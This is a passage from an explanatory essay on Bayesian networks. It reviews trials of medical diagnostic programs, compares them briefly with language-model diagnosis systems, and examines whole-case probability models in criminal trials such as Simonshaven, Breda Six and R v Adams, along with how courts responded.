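A much larger trial could separate some of these influences. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, installed the program in eight British hospitals, where more than 250 doctors took part. They compared 4,075 patients from before the program arrived with 12,662 from afterwards:

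| | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All these differences except the fall in deaths were statistically significant. But the trial compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. A missing diagnosis also counted as an error, and the first doctor left the diagnosis blank for 14% of patients in the earlier period but only 2% in the later one. Part of the improvement therefore came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often.

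Four of the hospitals divided 112 doctors into groups to test the parts of the package separately. Doctors who had only a printed form listing the findings to record for every patient went from 45.7% correct to 56.7%. Those who also used the computer reached 64.8%, and those who had both plus regular feedback on their own results reached at least 68%. The form alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement seen with the form and the computer together.

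The program's own accuracy was 68.2% in the 5,739 patients for whom both its answer and the final diagnosis were known, far below the 91.8% in Leeds. Doctors had not used it for patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, but including these patients raised the figure only slightly, to just over 70%. Accuracy probably fell partly because less experienced doctors were now collecting the findings. The commentary on de Dombal's work gives two more reasons: hospitals with different referral policies have different prior probabilities, and doctors in different places understood some terms on the form differently. Attempts to extend the program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion also failed.

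### Does a more realistic graph help?

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) tested whether simple Bayes loses much by treating findings as independent. It compared a simple Bayes version of Pathfinder, the network for lymph-node diseases, with a version that had arrows between related findings. The test used 53 difficult cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, the expert who had supplied the program's knowledge. Another pathologist entered what she saw under the microscope. Nathwani then rated each version's probabilities from zero to ten for how well they matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced them.

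The version with the extra arrows scored about one point higher, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). It was ahead by more than 1.5 points in 12 cases and behind by that much in three. The arrows between findings contributed to the better score in eight of those 12 cases, but the pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other in only three of the eight. In the other five, the arrows had helped earlier, when Nathwani was estimating the probabilities, because it is easier to say how often a disease gives large cells a certain colour if one first knows what kind of cells they are.

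Another success came from splitting a disease into two subtypes. The first always produces dead tissue, and the second never produces large numbers of plasma cells, so a lymph node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue rules out both. The simple version treated the subtypes as one disease and still listed the disease as a possibility.

The better version took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the simple one. Heckerman and Nathwani also estimated how much each version's mistakes would harm a patient. They concluded that the better version was worth the extra work and was at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. The comparison between versions is convincing, but the claim about expert accuracy is harder to accept because it rests on 53 cases and the program's builders ran the evaluation. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), Heckerman recalls that he, Nathwani and a colleague, Eric Horvitz,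 had also founded a company, Intellipath, to build such systems for other tissues. By 1991 practising pathologists were using a commercial version of Pathfinder.

Pathfinder's builders also used it to compare Bayesian inference with two other ways of handling uncertainty. They had begun with a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* reports that the Bayesian method performed best.

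In a companion to the paper that introduced QMR-DT, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared the network with QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. QMR ranked diseases with a scoring system instead of probabilities. On 23 written cases from a course for physicians, each with a single disease, they found no statistically significant difference in how high the two programs ranked the correct disease. QMR took between five and 20 seconds per case, and QMR-DT took 94 minutes on average.

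A test with 23 cases could easily miss a real difference, and QMR-DT's ability to consider several diseases at once could not help in cases with only one. A version that assumed only one disease did slightly better, though again not significantly. The researchers had also excluded 21 of the 62 cases they received because at least one program's knowledge base lacked the main diagnosis, but a doctor could not exclude a real patient for that reason.

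Spiegelhalter and colleagues presented CHILD, the network for "blue" babies, as a demonstration of what was technically possible. They also mention that an earlier flowchart algorithm, tested on 400 cases, was right for 76% of babies, compared with 64% for the hospital's doctors and 45% for the referring paediatricians. These figures can be mistaken for CHILD's results.

### Symptom checkers

Later networks reached far more people by going directly to the public. In *A System for Automated General Medical Diagnosis using Bayesian Networks*, Zagorecki, Orzechowski and Hołownia describe a website that the Polish company Infermedica had launched by 2013. Its graph resembled QMR-DT's, with a layer of more than 150 diseases above a layer of more than 600 symptoms, and noisy-OR tables that physicians had helped fill in. The program chose each question for the information it was likely to provide.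 It stopped when it had asked at least nine questions and one disease had a probability above 70%, or when it reached its question limit.

The company wanted each step to take less than a second, which was impossible with the whole network, so it split the network into smaller ones and tried to keep diseases with similar symptoms together. Diseases in separate networks can't explain each other away. If diseases A and B from the two-disease example were in separate networks, each with its own copy of the symptom, a positive test for A would leave the probability of B at 54.2%, when it should fall to 30.5%.

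The website made more than 97,000 diagnoses in just over two months, so people were willing to use such a program. It always advised them to see a doctor. Zagorecki and colleagues could not follow up the users, some of whom were only playing with the site, so nobody knows how many of the diagnoses were right, or whether diseases given a 70% probability were present 70% of the time.

Babylon Health, whose researchers tested the counterfactual rankings on written cases, also offered a symptom checker to the public. The checker ran on a different network, so those results don't show how accurate it was. The company collapsed in 2023. Its commercial failure is little evidence of whether the diagnostic method worked, but it does show that wide use and heavy investment are poor substitutes for published trials.

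### Why so few networks reach a clinic

Researchers have continued to publish many medical networks. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, examined 123 papers from 2012 to 2018, excluding those that used only simple Bayes. Many reported good accuracy on the data used to develop the network. Only 5% showed that the network also worked on other data, such as patients from a later period or another hospital. Three papers included a small study of whether the network might change doctors' decisions, and none reported a trial of its actual effect. Kyrimi and colleagues found no evidence that any of the networks was in clinical use.

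Some of these networks may have been in use anyway, since a hospital or company can adopt one without publishing anything about it. But the team included Norman Fenton, a leading advocate of Bayesian networks, so it had no obvious reason to make the results look bad. The drop from 91.8% to 68.2% in the abdominal pain trials shows why the missing tests matter.

Many of the papers also left out information that another hospital would need to test the network itself. Almost half did not give the complete graph, and only seven gave all the probability tables. When physicians had helped design the graph, the papers rarely described how the physicians had been questioned.

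Even a well-tested program may go unused. In a survey after the eight-hospital trial, 94% of the doctors who replied wanted the abdominal pain program to be more widely available, but 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. The later commentary puts the time at five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients.

Doctors also tend not to ask for help when they feel sure. The commentary describes a study in which junior doctors treating fractures were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. A program that doctors consult only when in doubt will miss many of these mistakes. The commentary concludes that such programs will be widely used only if they are part of the system that stores patients' records. Spiegelhalter and colleagues expected the same of CHILD. Entering data automatically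 from the record would save time, but no doctor would be there to explain what a blank means.

A trial can measure how a diagnostic program affects patients. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* describes one such trial, DDxBRO, in four Swiss emergency departments. Doctors diagnosed adults who had complaints such as abdominal pain, fever or fainting, either with or without a computer program that suggests possible diseases. The researchers then recorded any new diagnosis for the same complaint over the next 14 days. The same design would suit a Bayesian network, and would test the doctor and the program together.

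### Competition from language models

For general diagnosis, the strongest published results now come from systems built on language models. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

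These results compare the system with physicians, so they don't show how a Bayesian network would have done on the same cases. A network like QMR-DT would very likely have done much worse than the system. Someone has to add every disease and finding to a network in advance, and a third of the cases Middleton and colleagues received fell outside what their programs covered. A language model can also read a case in ordinary prose, without someone first converting it to a fixed list of findings.

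The figures also don't show whether the system's probabilities are calibrated. A program can name the right disease in most cases and still assign far too high a probability to its diagnosis in the rest. A Bayesian network isn't automatically calibrated either, but a physician can trace its answer back to particular table entries and correct them. A network is therefore most attractive for a narrow problem with good local data, where a treatment decision depends on the probability itself.

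Rabaey and colleagues combine the two methods by feeding a text classifier's output from patient notes into a Bayesian network. The combination improved calibration, but the patients were simulated, so systems of this kind are not yet ready for clinics to rely on.

### What an accuracy figure means for the next patient

If a program was right for 90% of the patients in a trial, then 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will diagnose the next patient correctly. This assumes that she comes from the same kind of population as the patients in the trial, and that we know nothing else about her. Once the program has given its answer, we also know which diagnosis it made, and that may change the estimate.

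In the two-disease example, consider everyone with the symptom, and suppose a program diagnoses disease A whenever the test is positive and rules it out whenever the test is negative. It is right for 93.8% of these patients:

| Test result | Share of patients | Program's answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10.9% | A present | 57.9% |
| Negative | 89.1% | A absent | 98.2% |
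| All | 100% | | 93.8% |

The 93.8% accuracy is an average over all patients, and once a patient's test result is known, her chance of a correct answer is higher or lower than that. A program that ignored the test and told everyone they didn't have A would miss every case but still be right 92.1% of the time, because A is uncommon.

The first trial in Leeds showed the same thing with real patients. When the computer classified a patient's pain as having no specific cause, it was right 136 times out of 137. But eight of the 304 patients had conditions that were not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could not diagnose them correctly. The 91.8% figure includes these eight patients as well as the 137.

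Many studies report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives a higher probability of disease to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Muñoz-Valencia, Quesada and colleagues (2023), in *Employing Bayesian Networks for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases*, reviewed 60 papers and found an average AUC above 75%. They conclude that Bayesian networks can be reliable aids to clinical decisions, but the AUC alone can't support this, because it depends only on how a network ranks patients.

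For example, if a specialist clinic used the two-disease network with the prior from general practice, every patient's odds of A would be 11 times too low. The network would give a patient with the symptom and a positive test a 57.9% probability of A instead of 93.8%. The wrong prior wouldn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC would be the same. Physicians could still use that order to decide whom to examine first, but if they treated only patients above a fixed probability, they would leave some untreated whose correct probability was above it.

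An average can also hide an error that rules out the right diagnosis for one kind of patient. In one of the 23 cases used to test QMR-DT, a man had primary aldosteronism, a disorder of the adrenal glands, but the network gave it a probability of zero. The priors came from rounded hospital statistics, which listed 3,000 patients with the disease and 3,000 women among them. The program calculated the number of men by subtraction, so the prior for men was zero, and no symptom or test result could raise it. Middleton and colleagues noticed the error only because they already knew the diagnosis. They replaced the zero with an estimate of 1,000 men and ran the case again.

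## Modelling a whole criminal case, and how courts have responded

Researchers can test a diagnostic network on thousands of patients whose diseases are later confirmed, but they can't test a network for a criminal case this way, because each case needs its own graph and the truth may never come out. We can still examine how such a network reaches its answer, and whether two people who model the same case build the same graph. Several courts, most of them Dutch, have had to decide what to do with experts who calculate the probability of guilt.

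### A death near Simonshaven

*Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) describes the case of a woman who died violently in 2011 while walking with her husband in a recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. The couple had marital problems and lived apart. The husband said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he had woken to find her dead beside him. The trial court convicted him of manslaughter based on circumstantial evidence and witness accounts of his earlier aggression.

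New evidence then showed that another man had killed three women in the same area. He had a map with crosses near the murder scenes, and some of the marked places had pits where, according to an accomplice, he used to hide. Investigators found nothing to link him to the Simonshaven death, and the appeal court convicted the husband again.

Fenton and colleagues put both accounts into one network, using the idioms described earlier. The prosecution's node, "defendant killed her", depends on his motive, his capability and the number of people in the wood. It leads to nodes for his gun, which he may have used in the attack and thrown away at a pumping station. The defence's node, "man in bushes killed her", leads to nodes for the police search, which found nobody, and for the evidence about the other killer. The defence could argue that the police were slow to close off the area, so a man could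 have escaped before the search.

The husband's credibility connects the two accounts. His statements may be unreliable because he has a criminal background, because he killed his wife, or because a real attacker left him confused. Confusion after an attack would support his innocence, so a mistake in his story does not necessarily count against him.

The team added a constraint node to make the accounts mutually exclusive, which built in the assumption that exactly one of the two men killed her. Someone at the workshop where the team built the network suggested a mafia killing, but the team left this out because the defence had not proposed it.

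As explained earlier, a simple constraint can shift the prior probabilities. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, reports that the team used the simple version here and believed the error was small. The corrected version requires the separate probability of each killer node. Meester points out that if the team could calculate those probabilities, they could have used a single two-state node from the start, an option they had ruled out because its tables would be too large.

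### From 1% to 74%

Before any evidence, the network gives a probability of guilt of just over 1%, mainly because many people could have been in the wood. Fenton and colleagues then entered the evidence in stages. The last column of the table follows from their rounded percentages, so it is approximate:

| Evidence added | Probability of guilt | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% | × 25 |
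| Associates say he owned that type of gun; a witness saw a car at the pumping station | 53% | × 4 |
| Forensic findings about the gun | 93% | × 12 |
| He says they were walking, but a witness saw a couple making love | 96% | × 2 |
| Police handled the scene badly and found no man in the bushes | 80% | ÷ 6 |
| Evidence about the other killer, and the husband's claim that the man in the bushes did it | 46% | ÷ 5 |
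| The other killer does not fit the husband's description | 74% | × 3 |

The evidence of motive and capability produces the largest step, larger than the gun's. That step implies that this evidence was about 25 times as probable if the husband killed her as if he did not. The ratio seems high, since many innocent husbands have an unhappy marriage and enough strength to kill. In the network, guilt requires motive and capability, so evidence for them counts heavily.

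The other killer lowers the probability of guilt to 46%, but adding his mismatch with the husband's description raises it to only six points below what it was before anyone mentioned him. The husband's credibility starts at 55%, falls below 1% and ends at 4%.

The final probability of 74% is below the team's 95% threshold for conviction, although the real courts convicted. This does not show that the courts were wrong, because the team spent only about 25 hours in total on the model and left out some of the evidence, such as testimony that the couple had recently become friendlier. The team also recognised later that some nodes were too crude. For example, a visit to the scene during the appeal suggested that the witness who reported the couple making love would have had difficulty seeing people at all. He may have been honest but mistaken, and the network has only one node for both honesty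 and accuracy.

### How firm the answer is

Fenton and colleagues tested the 74% probability of guilt with a sensitivity analysis. If the forensic evidence has no credibility, the probability drops to about 18%. They also varied each of the network's 99 independent probabilities, one at a time, across its full range. Only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two above 99%.

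Three of the seven would have to become certainties, which the team considered unreasonable. One of the two most influential entries was the chance that police who had handled the scene badly would fail to find a killer in the bushes. The team had put this at 50%. Lowering it to 7.7% would raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and lowering it to 1.5% would raise it to 99%.

The team concluded that the model was "reasonably robust". But they varied these entries one at a time, so the test misses smaller changes that have a large effect only in combination. To get from 74% to 95%, the odds of guilt must rise by a factor of 6.7. Two changes that each raise the odds by a factor of 2.6 would be enough if their effects multiply. Either change alone would give only 88%, so neither would be among the seven.

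The number of people in the wood is a more serious problem. If the user changes it to ten and leaves the other evidence unchanged, the probability of guilt rises to just over 95%. Discussions of this case led the team to develop the opportunity prior, which they think would probably have given a lower number than the network assumed. They might therefore choose a different number now, and that could move the probability of guilt across their threshold for conviction.

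Meester's main objection is that two teams who model the same case will produce very different networks. Christian Dahlman had also drawn an unpublished network for Simonshaven, which Meester found very different from this one. The sensitivity analysis moved each entry across its full range, so Meester unfairly describes it as covering only small changes. But it used the same graph throughout, so it could not show what result Dahlman's graph would have given.

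Meester also doubts that anyone can justify the numbers. Dahlman's published analysis used a series of likelihood ratios. It gave one bundle of evidence a ratio of 5, and Meester asks why it should not be 2 or 25. The difference grows quickly when a case has several such items. Five independent items with a ratio of 2 multiply the odds by 32, while five with a ratio of 25 multiply them by almost ten million.

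Fenton and colleagues reply that a judge has to make these judgements anyway. A network replaces unspoken opinions with numbers that other people can test and challenge. The step for motive and capability supports this argument, because a defence lawyer could ask the builders to justify the factor of 25 but would find it harder to question a judge who wrote only that the husband "had a motive". This is a good reason to build a network, but it does not make 74% a reliable estimate of the probability of guilt.

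### Two builders and one robbery

Meester's prediction that different builders will produce different networks can be tested against *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, in which Hampson and van Leeuwen separately modelled the same Dutch verdict from 2025. An appeal court had convicted a man of robbing a supermarket at gunpoint by combining many weak pieces of evidence, including camera footage, eyewitness accounts, the robber's gait and phone location data. An outside expert chose the case, and the two builders used only the evidence mentioned in the verdict.

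Each first drew a graph without numbers, then filled in the tables and changed the graph where necessary. One built it from idioms and the other from scenarios:

| | Idioms | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before adding numbers | 23 | 52 |
| Nodes after adding numbers | 24 | 52 |
| Arrows before adding numbers | 29 | 57 |
| Arrows after adding numbers | 25 | 56 |
| Total time | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours |

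The networks differ in size partly because the builder who used idioms had a free version of the software, which limited the size of the network, and so had to leave out some evidence. Hampson and van Leeuwen reported only the graphs, not the probabilities of guilt. Two graphs of very different sizes might still give similar answers, so this comparison does not test Meester's stronger claim about the numerical results.

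Once the builders needed numbers, the graphs changed more than the totals show. The larger network still had 52 nodes, but only 34 of the variables were the same. While filling in the table for the gun, the other builder realised that the graph needed a separate node for whether the robber's gun was gold. The same builder also removed an arrow between two eyewitnesses' statements. Both builders said they made these changes because of the numbers, and would not have made them just by thinking about the case for longer.

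The builders also found vague wording when they assigned the numbers. A node called "CCTV" could mean that a camera existed, that it recorded the robbery, or that the man in the recording was the defendant. The builders renamed about a quarter of their nodes but still had to ask each other what some nodes meant.

Neither builder found a clear error of probability in the court's reasoning, but by drawing the graphs they found gaps that would be useful to raise with a court. The court had treated the defendant's car as a match for the one on camera without saying how common such cars were. It had also assumed that several sightings were of the same man. But the study involved one case and two specialists, who were also its authors, so it cannot show how well judges would do.

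### What happened, and who did it

In *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence*, Di Bello (2026) considers whether an ordinary Bayesian network can express the reasoning in a criminal case at all. Di Bello uses the Connecticut case *State v. Evans* (2025), in which the prosecution said that Evans had shot a man outside his apartment after a dispute over money.

A camera near the apartment recorded a man getting out of a dark SUV shortly after four in the morning, walking towards the building and returning about four minutes later. The victim's brother and girlfriend identified him as Evans from a still image, and the SUV was consistent with Evans's Cadillac. Eleven days after the shooting, investigators recovered the gun at a nature centre. Evans's phone had connected to a nearby mast the day after the shooting.

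The simplest network has an arrow from guilt to each piece of evidence. Di Bello uses illustrative likelihood ratios of 3 for the identification, 5 for the SUV, 4 for the phone, and 2 each for the gun and the video. Together they multiply the odds of guilt by 240, which raises a prior probability of 1% to about 71%.

But the identification and the SUV are evidence that Evans was near the scene, not direct evidence that he fired the gun. A better graph puts a node for his presence between them and guilt. Suppose the killer had to be there, and Evans had a 20% chance of being there if he was innocent. The two items have a combined ratio of 3 × 5 = 15 for his presence, but for his guilt the ratio is only

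15 / (0.2 × 15 + 0.8) = 3.9

Even certain proof of his presence could not raise this above 5, because an innocent Evans would be there one time in five.

Di Bello argues that this graph is still wrong, because it treats the identification by itself as evidence of Evans's presence. Recognising Evans in the picture places him near the building only if the video shows a man near the building. The video establishes that an event happened, and the identification adds who took part in it. In the same way, the gun shows that someone left it at the nature centre, and the phone suggests that Evans was there, which would not count against him without the gun.

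A builder can put this reasoning into a probability table. The node "Evans was near the scene" has two parents, "the man in the video was near the scene" and "the man in the video was Evans". If both are true, Evans was certainly there. Suppose that otherwise his chance of being there is 1%. If the video certainly shows the scene and the man is 90% likely to be Evans, the probability that Evans was there is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 90.1%. If the video shows another street, the probability stays at 1%, however good the identification is.

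So the network can give a sensible answer, but Di Bello objects that it contains only one instance of a general rule: if the man in the video is Evans, everything true of that man is true of Evans. The builder has to write out another instance for every relevant person, place and object. Some evidence also supports the link between two statements rather than either statement alone. For example, the timing of the video makes it likely that whoever walked to the building was the killer. The builder can represent this in the tables or with extra nodes, but someone reading the graph could no longer see how the inference works.

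Di Bello would prefer to combine probability with first-order logic, which can state rules about any person or place. Multi-entity Bayesian networks already do this, but their developers did not design them for legal cases. The objection is about how easily people can build and read a network. It does not show that a carefully built one gives the wrong answer. Building the larger robbery network did prove difficult. Its builder drew the events of the crime separately from the defendant's actions and joined them with nodes for identification, but was sometimes confused about how to do this and simplified these nodes when filling in the tables.

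### The Breda Six

Dutch courts first considered a whole-case calculation in the Breda Six case. Three young men and three young women had been convicted of killing a woman in her son's restaurant in 1993, mainly because the women had confessed. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case because of doubts about the confessions. For the new appeal, the prosecution submitted an 80-page report by Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist who had used Bayesian methods in his research. The court appointed Prakken to assess the report, and *A new use case for argumentation support tools* (Prakken, 2018) describes the report and the dispute over it.

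Alkemade concluded that the probability that at least one of the six was involved was 99.7%. The report used simple Bayes rather than a Bayesian network, multiplying the likelihood ratios of the pieces of evidence as if they were independent given the hypothesis. The choice of hypothesis also limited the figure's use to the court. In Fenton (2015), *The use of Bayes in the Netherlands Appeal Court*, Prakken objects that "involved" might mean no more than knowing about the crime. The 99.7% was also compatible with the innocence of any one defendant, and even of all three men.

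Fenton gives an example of how the independence assumption could mislead. Anonymous informants had named three of the six to the police. Investigators later discovered that two of the others, who supposedly knew those three, worked next door to the restaurant. Even if all six were innocent, this need not be a remarkable coincidence, because a malicious informant who knew about the jobs might have chosen this group to make the accusation believable.

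Suppose each fact alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Simple Bayes multiplies the two ratios to get 100. If the jobs next door made a false accusation five times as probable, the ratio for the accusation would fall to 2, and the total to 20. Fenton built a small network for this pattern, and under a range of reasonable assumptions it gave a much lower probability of guilt than Alkemade's calculation. Alkemade told Fenton he had concerns about this account of his work, and Alkemade's report did explain the limits of calculating by hand. A colleague, Richard Gill, also said that Alkemade had defined the pieces of evidence carefully so that he could defend treating them as independent.

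Prakken's broader objection, that knowing the mathematics of probability does not make someone an expert in every kind of evidence in a case, would also apply to a network. Alkemade needed such expertise to choose the hypotheses, the dependencies and the numbers. The evidence included the stiffening of a body after death, bloodstains, hairs, the reliability of witnesses and how often people confess.

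In October 2015 the appeal court in The Hague convicted all six again, without relying on Alkemade's conclusions. It accepted him as an expert but found too little scientific agreement that the method was reliable in complex cases, where many findings depend on one another. It also noted that experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate their probabilities.

### Where the Dutch courts drew the line

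Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, traces the rulings that followed. Dutch courts set aside whole-case analyses from both sides, while continuing to accept likelihood ratios for individual forensic findings:

| Court and date | What the court considered | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague appeal court, October 2015 | Prosecution's analysis of the Breda Six case | Set aside |
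| Zeeland-West-Brabant district court, May 2016 | Defence's analysis of a whole case | Set aside |
| 's-Hertogenbosch appeal court, November 2016 | Prosecution's analysis of a series of arson cases | Set aside |
| 's-Hertogenbosch appeal court, May 2017 | Prosecution's request to appoint Alkemade | Refused |
| 's-Hertogenbosch appeal court, February 2018 | Defence's analysis from the May 2016 case | Set aside |
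| 's-Hertogenbosch appeal court, November 2020 | Bayesian assessment of forensic evidence | Accepted |

The arson case concerned fires in the small town of Oosterland. Alkemade put the probability that the defendant was involved in several of them at 99.8% or more, and Prakken again criticised the report. The court convicted the man of seven fires and acquitted him of nine, a distinction it could not have drawn from a single probability for "several" fires.

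In the May 2016 case, the defence expert Ton Derksen had calculated that the defendant was probably innocent. The district court called Bayes' theorem "controversial" and said that probability theory could not be used to decide the final question of guilt. On appeal, the court in 's-Hertogenbosch criticised Derksen's selection of facts as arbitrary and said that the Bayesian method assumes the pieces of evidence are all independent of each other once the hypothesis is given.

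Mackor points out that this is a mistake. Simple Bayes makes that assumption, but a Bayesian network can represent dependent evidence. The theorem is not controversial either, and Dutch courts rely on it whenever they accept a likelihood ratio. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has reported its findings this way since about 2005. For example, its experts may say that a shoe print is "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made it than if another shoe with a similar profile and size did. On the institute's scale, this means 100 to 10,000 times as likely. The expert does not say how probable it is that the suspect's shoe made the print, because that also depends on the rest of the case.

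In its 2020 ruling, the court said that forensic institutes agree on using the method for forensic evidence alone, and that the dispute is about using it for a whole case. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed complaints about Bayesian evidence in August 2020 and June 2021 without clarifying the matter.

Mackor thinks the courts were right to set aside the experts' whole-case analyses, but for a different reason than the courts gave. An expert who chooses the hypotheses, selects the evidence and estimates its strength is doing the judge's job. If another expert would make different choices, the verdict could depend on which expert the court appointed. This objection is better than doubts about Bayes' theorem, and it would apply even to a network with no mathematical errors.

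### The English cases

English judges had already considered a calculation that left these choices to the jury. In the 1990s Denis Adams stood trial for rape after his DNA matched a sample from the crime. The prosecution put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued that it might be as high as 1 in 2 million. The victim failed to pick Adams out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A statistician for the defence explained to the jurors how to use Bayes' theorem to combine all the evidence, based on their own probability estimates.

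The calculation could have made a difference. Suppose a juror thought that 200,000 men could have committed the crime, and that the victim's failure to identify Adams was nine times as probable if he was innocent than if he was guilty, and his alibi twice as probable. The probability of guilt is then 98% if the match probability is 1 in 200 million, but only 36% if it is 1 in 2 million, although a match that rare may sound conclusive.

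The jury convicted Adams. In *R v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not adequately explained how jurors could weigh the evidence without Bayes' theorem. It also criticised the use of the theorem, saying it would draw jurors into unnecessary complexity and away from their proper task. A second jury received a questionnaire to help with the calculation and convicted him again. The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal in 1997 and repeated its objections.

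The Dutch and English courts thus took a similar position, that an expert may tell the court how strong a DNA match is but should not turn the whole case into a calculation. But Mackor's reason does not explain the English rulings, because the jurors in Adams were supposed to choose the numbers themselves. The English court was more worried about whether ordinary jurors could use the method. In the Netherlands, professional judges decide criminal cases without a jury. They have more opportunity to learn the method and must give reasons for their verdicts.

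English judges have disagreed about using probability even in cases without a jury. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, defend its use in two family court rulings, from 2014 and 2017, against criticism by the Court of Appeal in *Re A* (2018). Hunt is a mathematician and Mostyn was a High Court judge. They argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradicting themselves, but do not claim that good fact-finding requires a Bayesian calculation.

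### Checking a verdict with a network

Mackor proposes that judges first reach a provisional verdict in the usual way and then build a network themselves with the help of the court's forensic adviser. If the two results differ, the judges would look for a mistake in either one. The judges would keep control of the evidence, and the network would not decide the case.

Drawing the graph could help even before any numbers are added. Judges have to ask whether two witnesses spoke to each other to decide whether to put an arrow between their statements. They also have to ask whether the expert's likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA it is or how it got there to connect a DNA trace to the crime. Mackor also wants judges to try a range of numbers, because people find it hard to combine several likelihood ratios in their heads.

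A rough calculation may be enough to reveal a problem in judges' reasoning. Suppose the judges are convinced of a man's guilt, but agree on a prior probability of 1% and likelihood ratios of 10 for a forensic finding, 5 for one witness and 4 for another. Together these make the probability of guilt only 67%. If the judges then learn that the second witness merely repeated what the first had said, it drops to 34%. They may have good reasons to change their numbers, but their confidence doesn't follow from the ones they first chose.

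Spaic, in *What goes around comes around*, argues that Mackor's objection to experts also undermines this proposal, because the choices of hypotheses, evidence and dependencies shape the answer no matter who makes them. Spaic adds that a forensic adviser could influence the judges without anyone noticing. Spaic is right about the adviser, but the law gives judges the authority to make these choices, and they already make them when they reach a verdict without a network. Writing the choices down gives judges no new power, although the choices may still be wrong.

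Judges might also adjust the network until its result matches their own view. In the Simonshaven model, changing the number of people in the wood alone raised the probability of guilt from 74% to above 95%. The check would be more independent if each judge wrote down the important numbers before seeing the result, and the judges then compared their reasons for any large differences.

Time is another obstacle. In the robbery study, the builder of the larger network needed 5.5 hours to read the verdict and draw the graph, and another four to add the numbers. After talking to legal professionals, Hampson and van Leeuwen concluded that even the first 5.5 hours might be too much for judges deciding a case. Leaving out the numbers would save time and avoid arguments about where they came from. But adding the numbers led both builders to correct their graphs, so a check without them may miss important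 mistakes.

A list of questions is an alternative that takes less work. *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) turns common errors of probability into short sequences of questions for judges to ask while they deliberate and write their verdict. The list begins with questions about the main hypothesis, the alternatives and the available evidence. It leaves out one known error, underestimating the combined strength of several independent pieces of evidence, because explaining it requires numbers. Judges who use only the list might therefore fail to notice when many weak clues add up to a strong case, as the court believed they did in the supermarket robbery.

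A network can also be useful after the verdict. In *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016) developed a method to help lawyers decide whether new forensic evidence justifies an appeal. They based it on a case in which the court had convicted someone mainly because of an audio recording, and a later analysis found sounds that nobody had considered at the trial. The network only has to show whether the new evidence could matter enough for a court to reconsider the case, which is much easier than establishing the probability of guilt.

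Hampson has not yet tested the list of questions, and Mackor's group is still studying whether judges can build sound networks. A useful experiment would give panels of judges the same case file with a hidden flaw, such as two witnesses who had discussed their stories. Some panels would deliberate as usual, while others would also use the questions or build a network. The researchers could then count how many panels in each group found the flaw and how many wrongly objected to sound evidence.

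## Whether a population frequency can justify a verdict on one person

A physician or a judge can use a Bayesian network to calculate a probability for one person. In the two-disease example, a patient with the symptom and a positive test has a 57.9% probability of disease A, because 57.9% of such patients have it. But she either has A or doesn't, and philosophers disagree about what the percentage means for her. Lawyers also disagree about whether a court may act on such a figure, even when nobody disputes the number.

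### What "58%" means for one patient

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie said she had had a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a faulty gene. Her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number seems to have come from a genetic testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether she was right to treat this group figure as her own risk.

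On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion in a group, or the value that a proportion approaches over a long series of trials. The 58% therefore describes the group of patients who have the symptom and a positive test. It would apply to an individual patient only if all these patients were identical in every relevant respect, as repeated tosses of one coin might be, but patients always differ in some of those respects.

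On the propensity view, which the philosopher Karl Popper championed, a probability is a tendency in the thing itself, as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it. This would give the patient a probability of her own, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure it except through frequencies. The view also suits diagnosis badly, because a healthy person may have a tendency to develop A next year, but this patient already has A or doesn't, just as a defendant either committed the crime or didn't.

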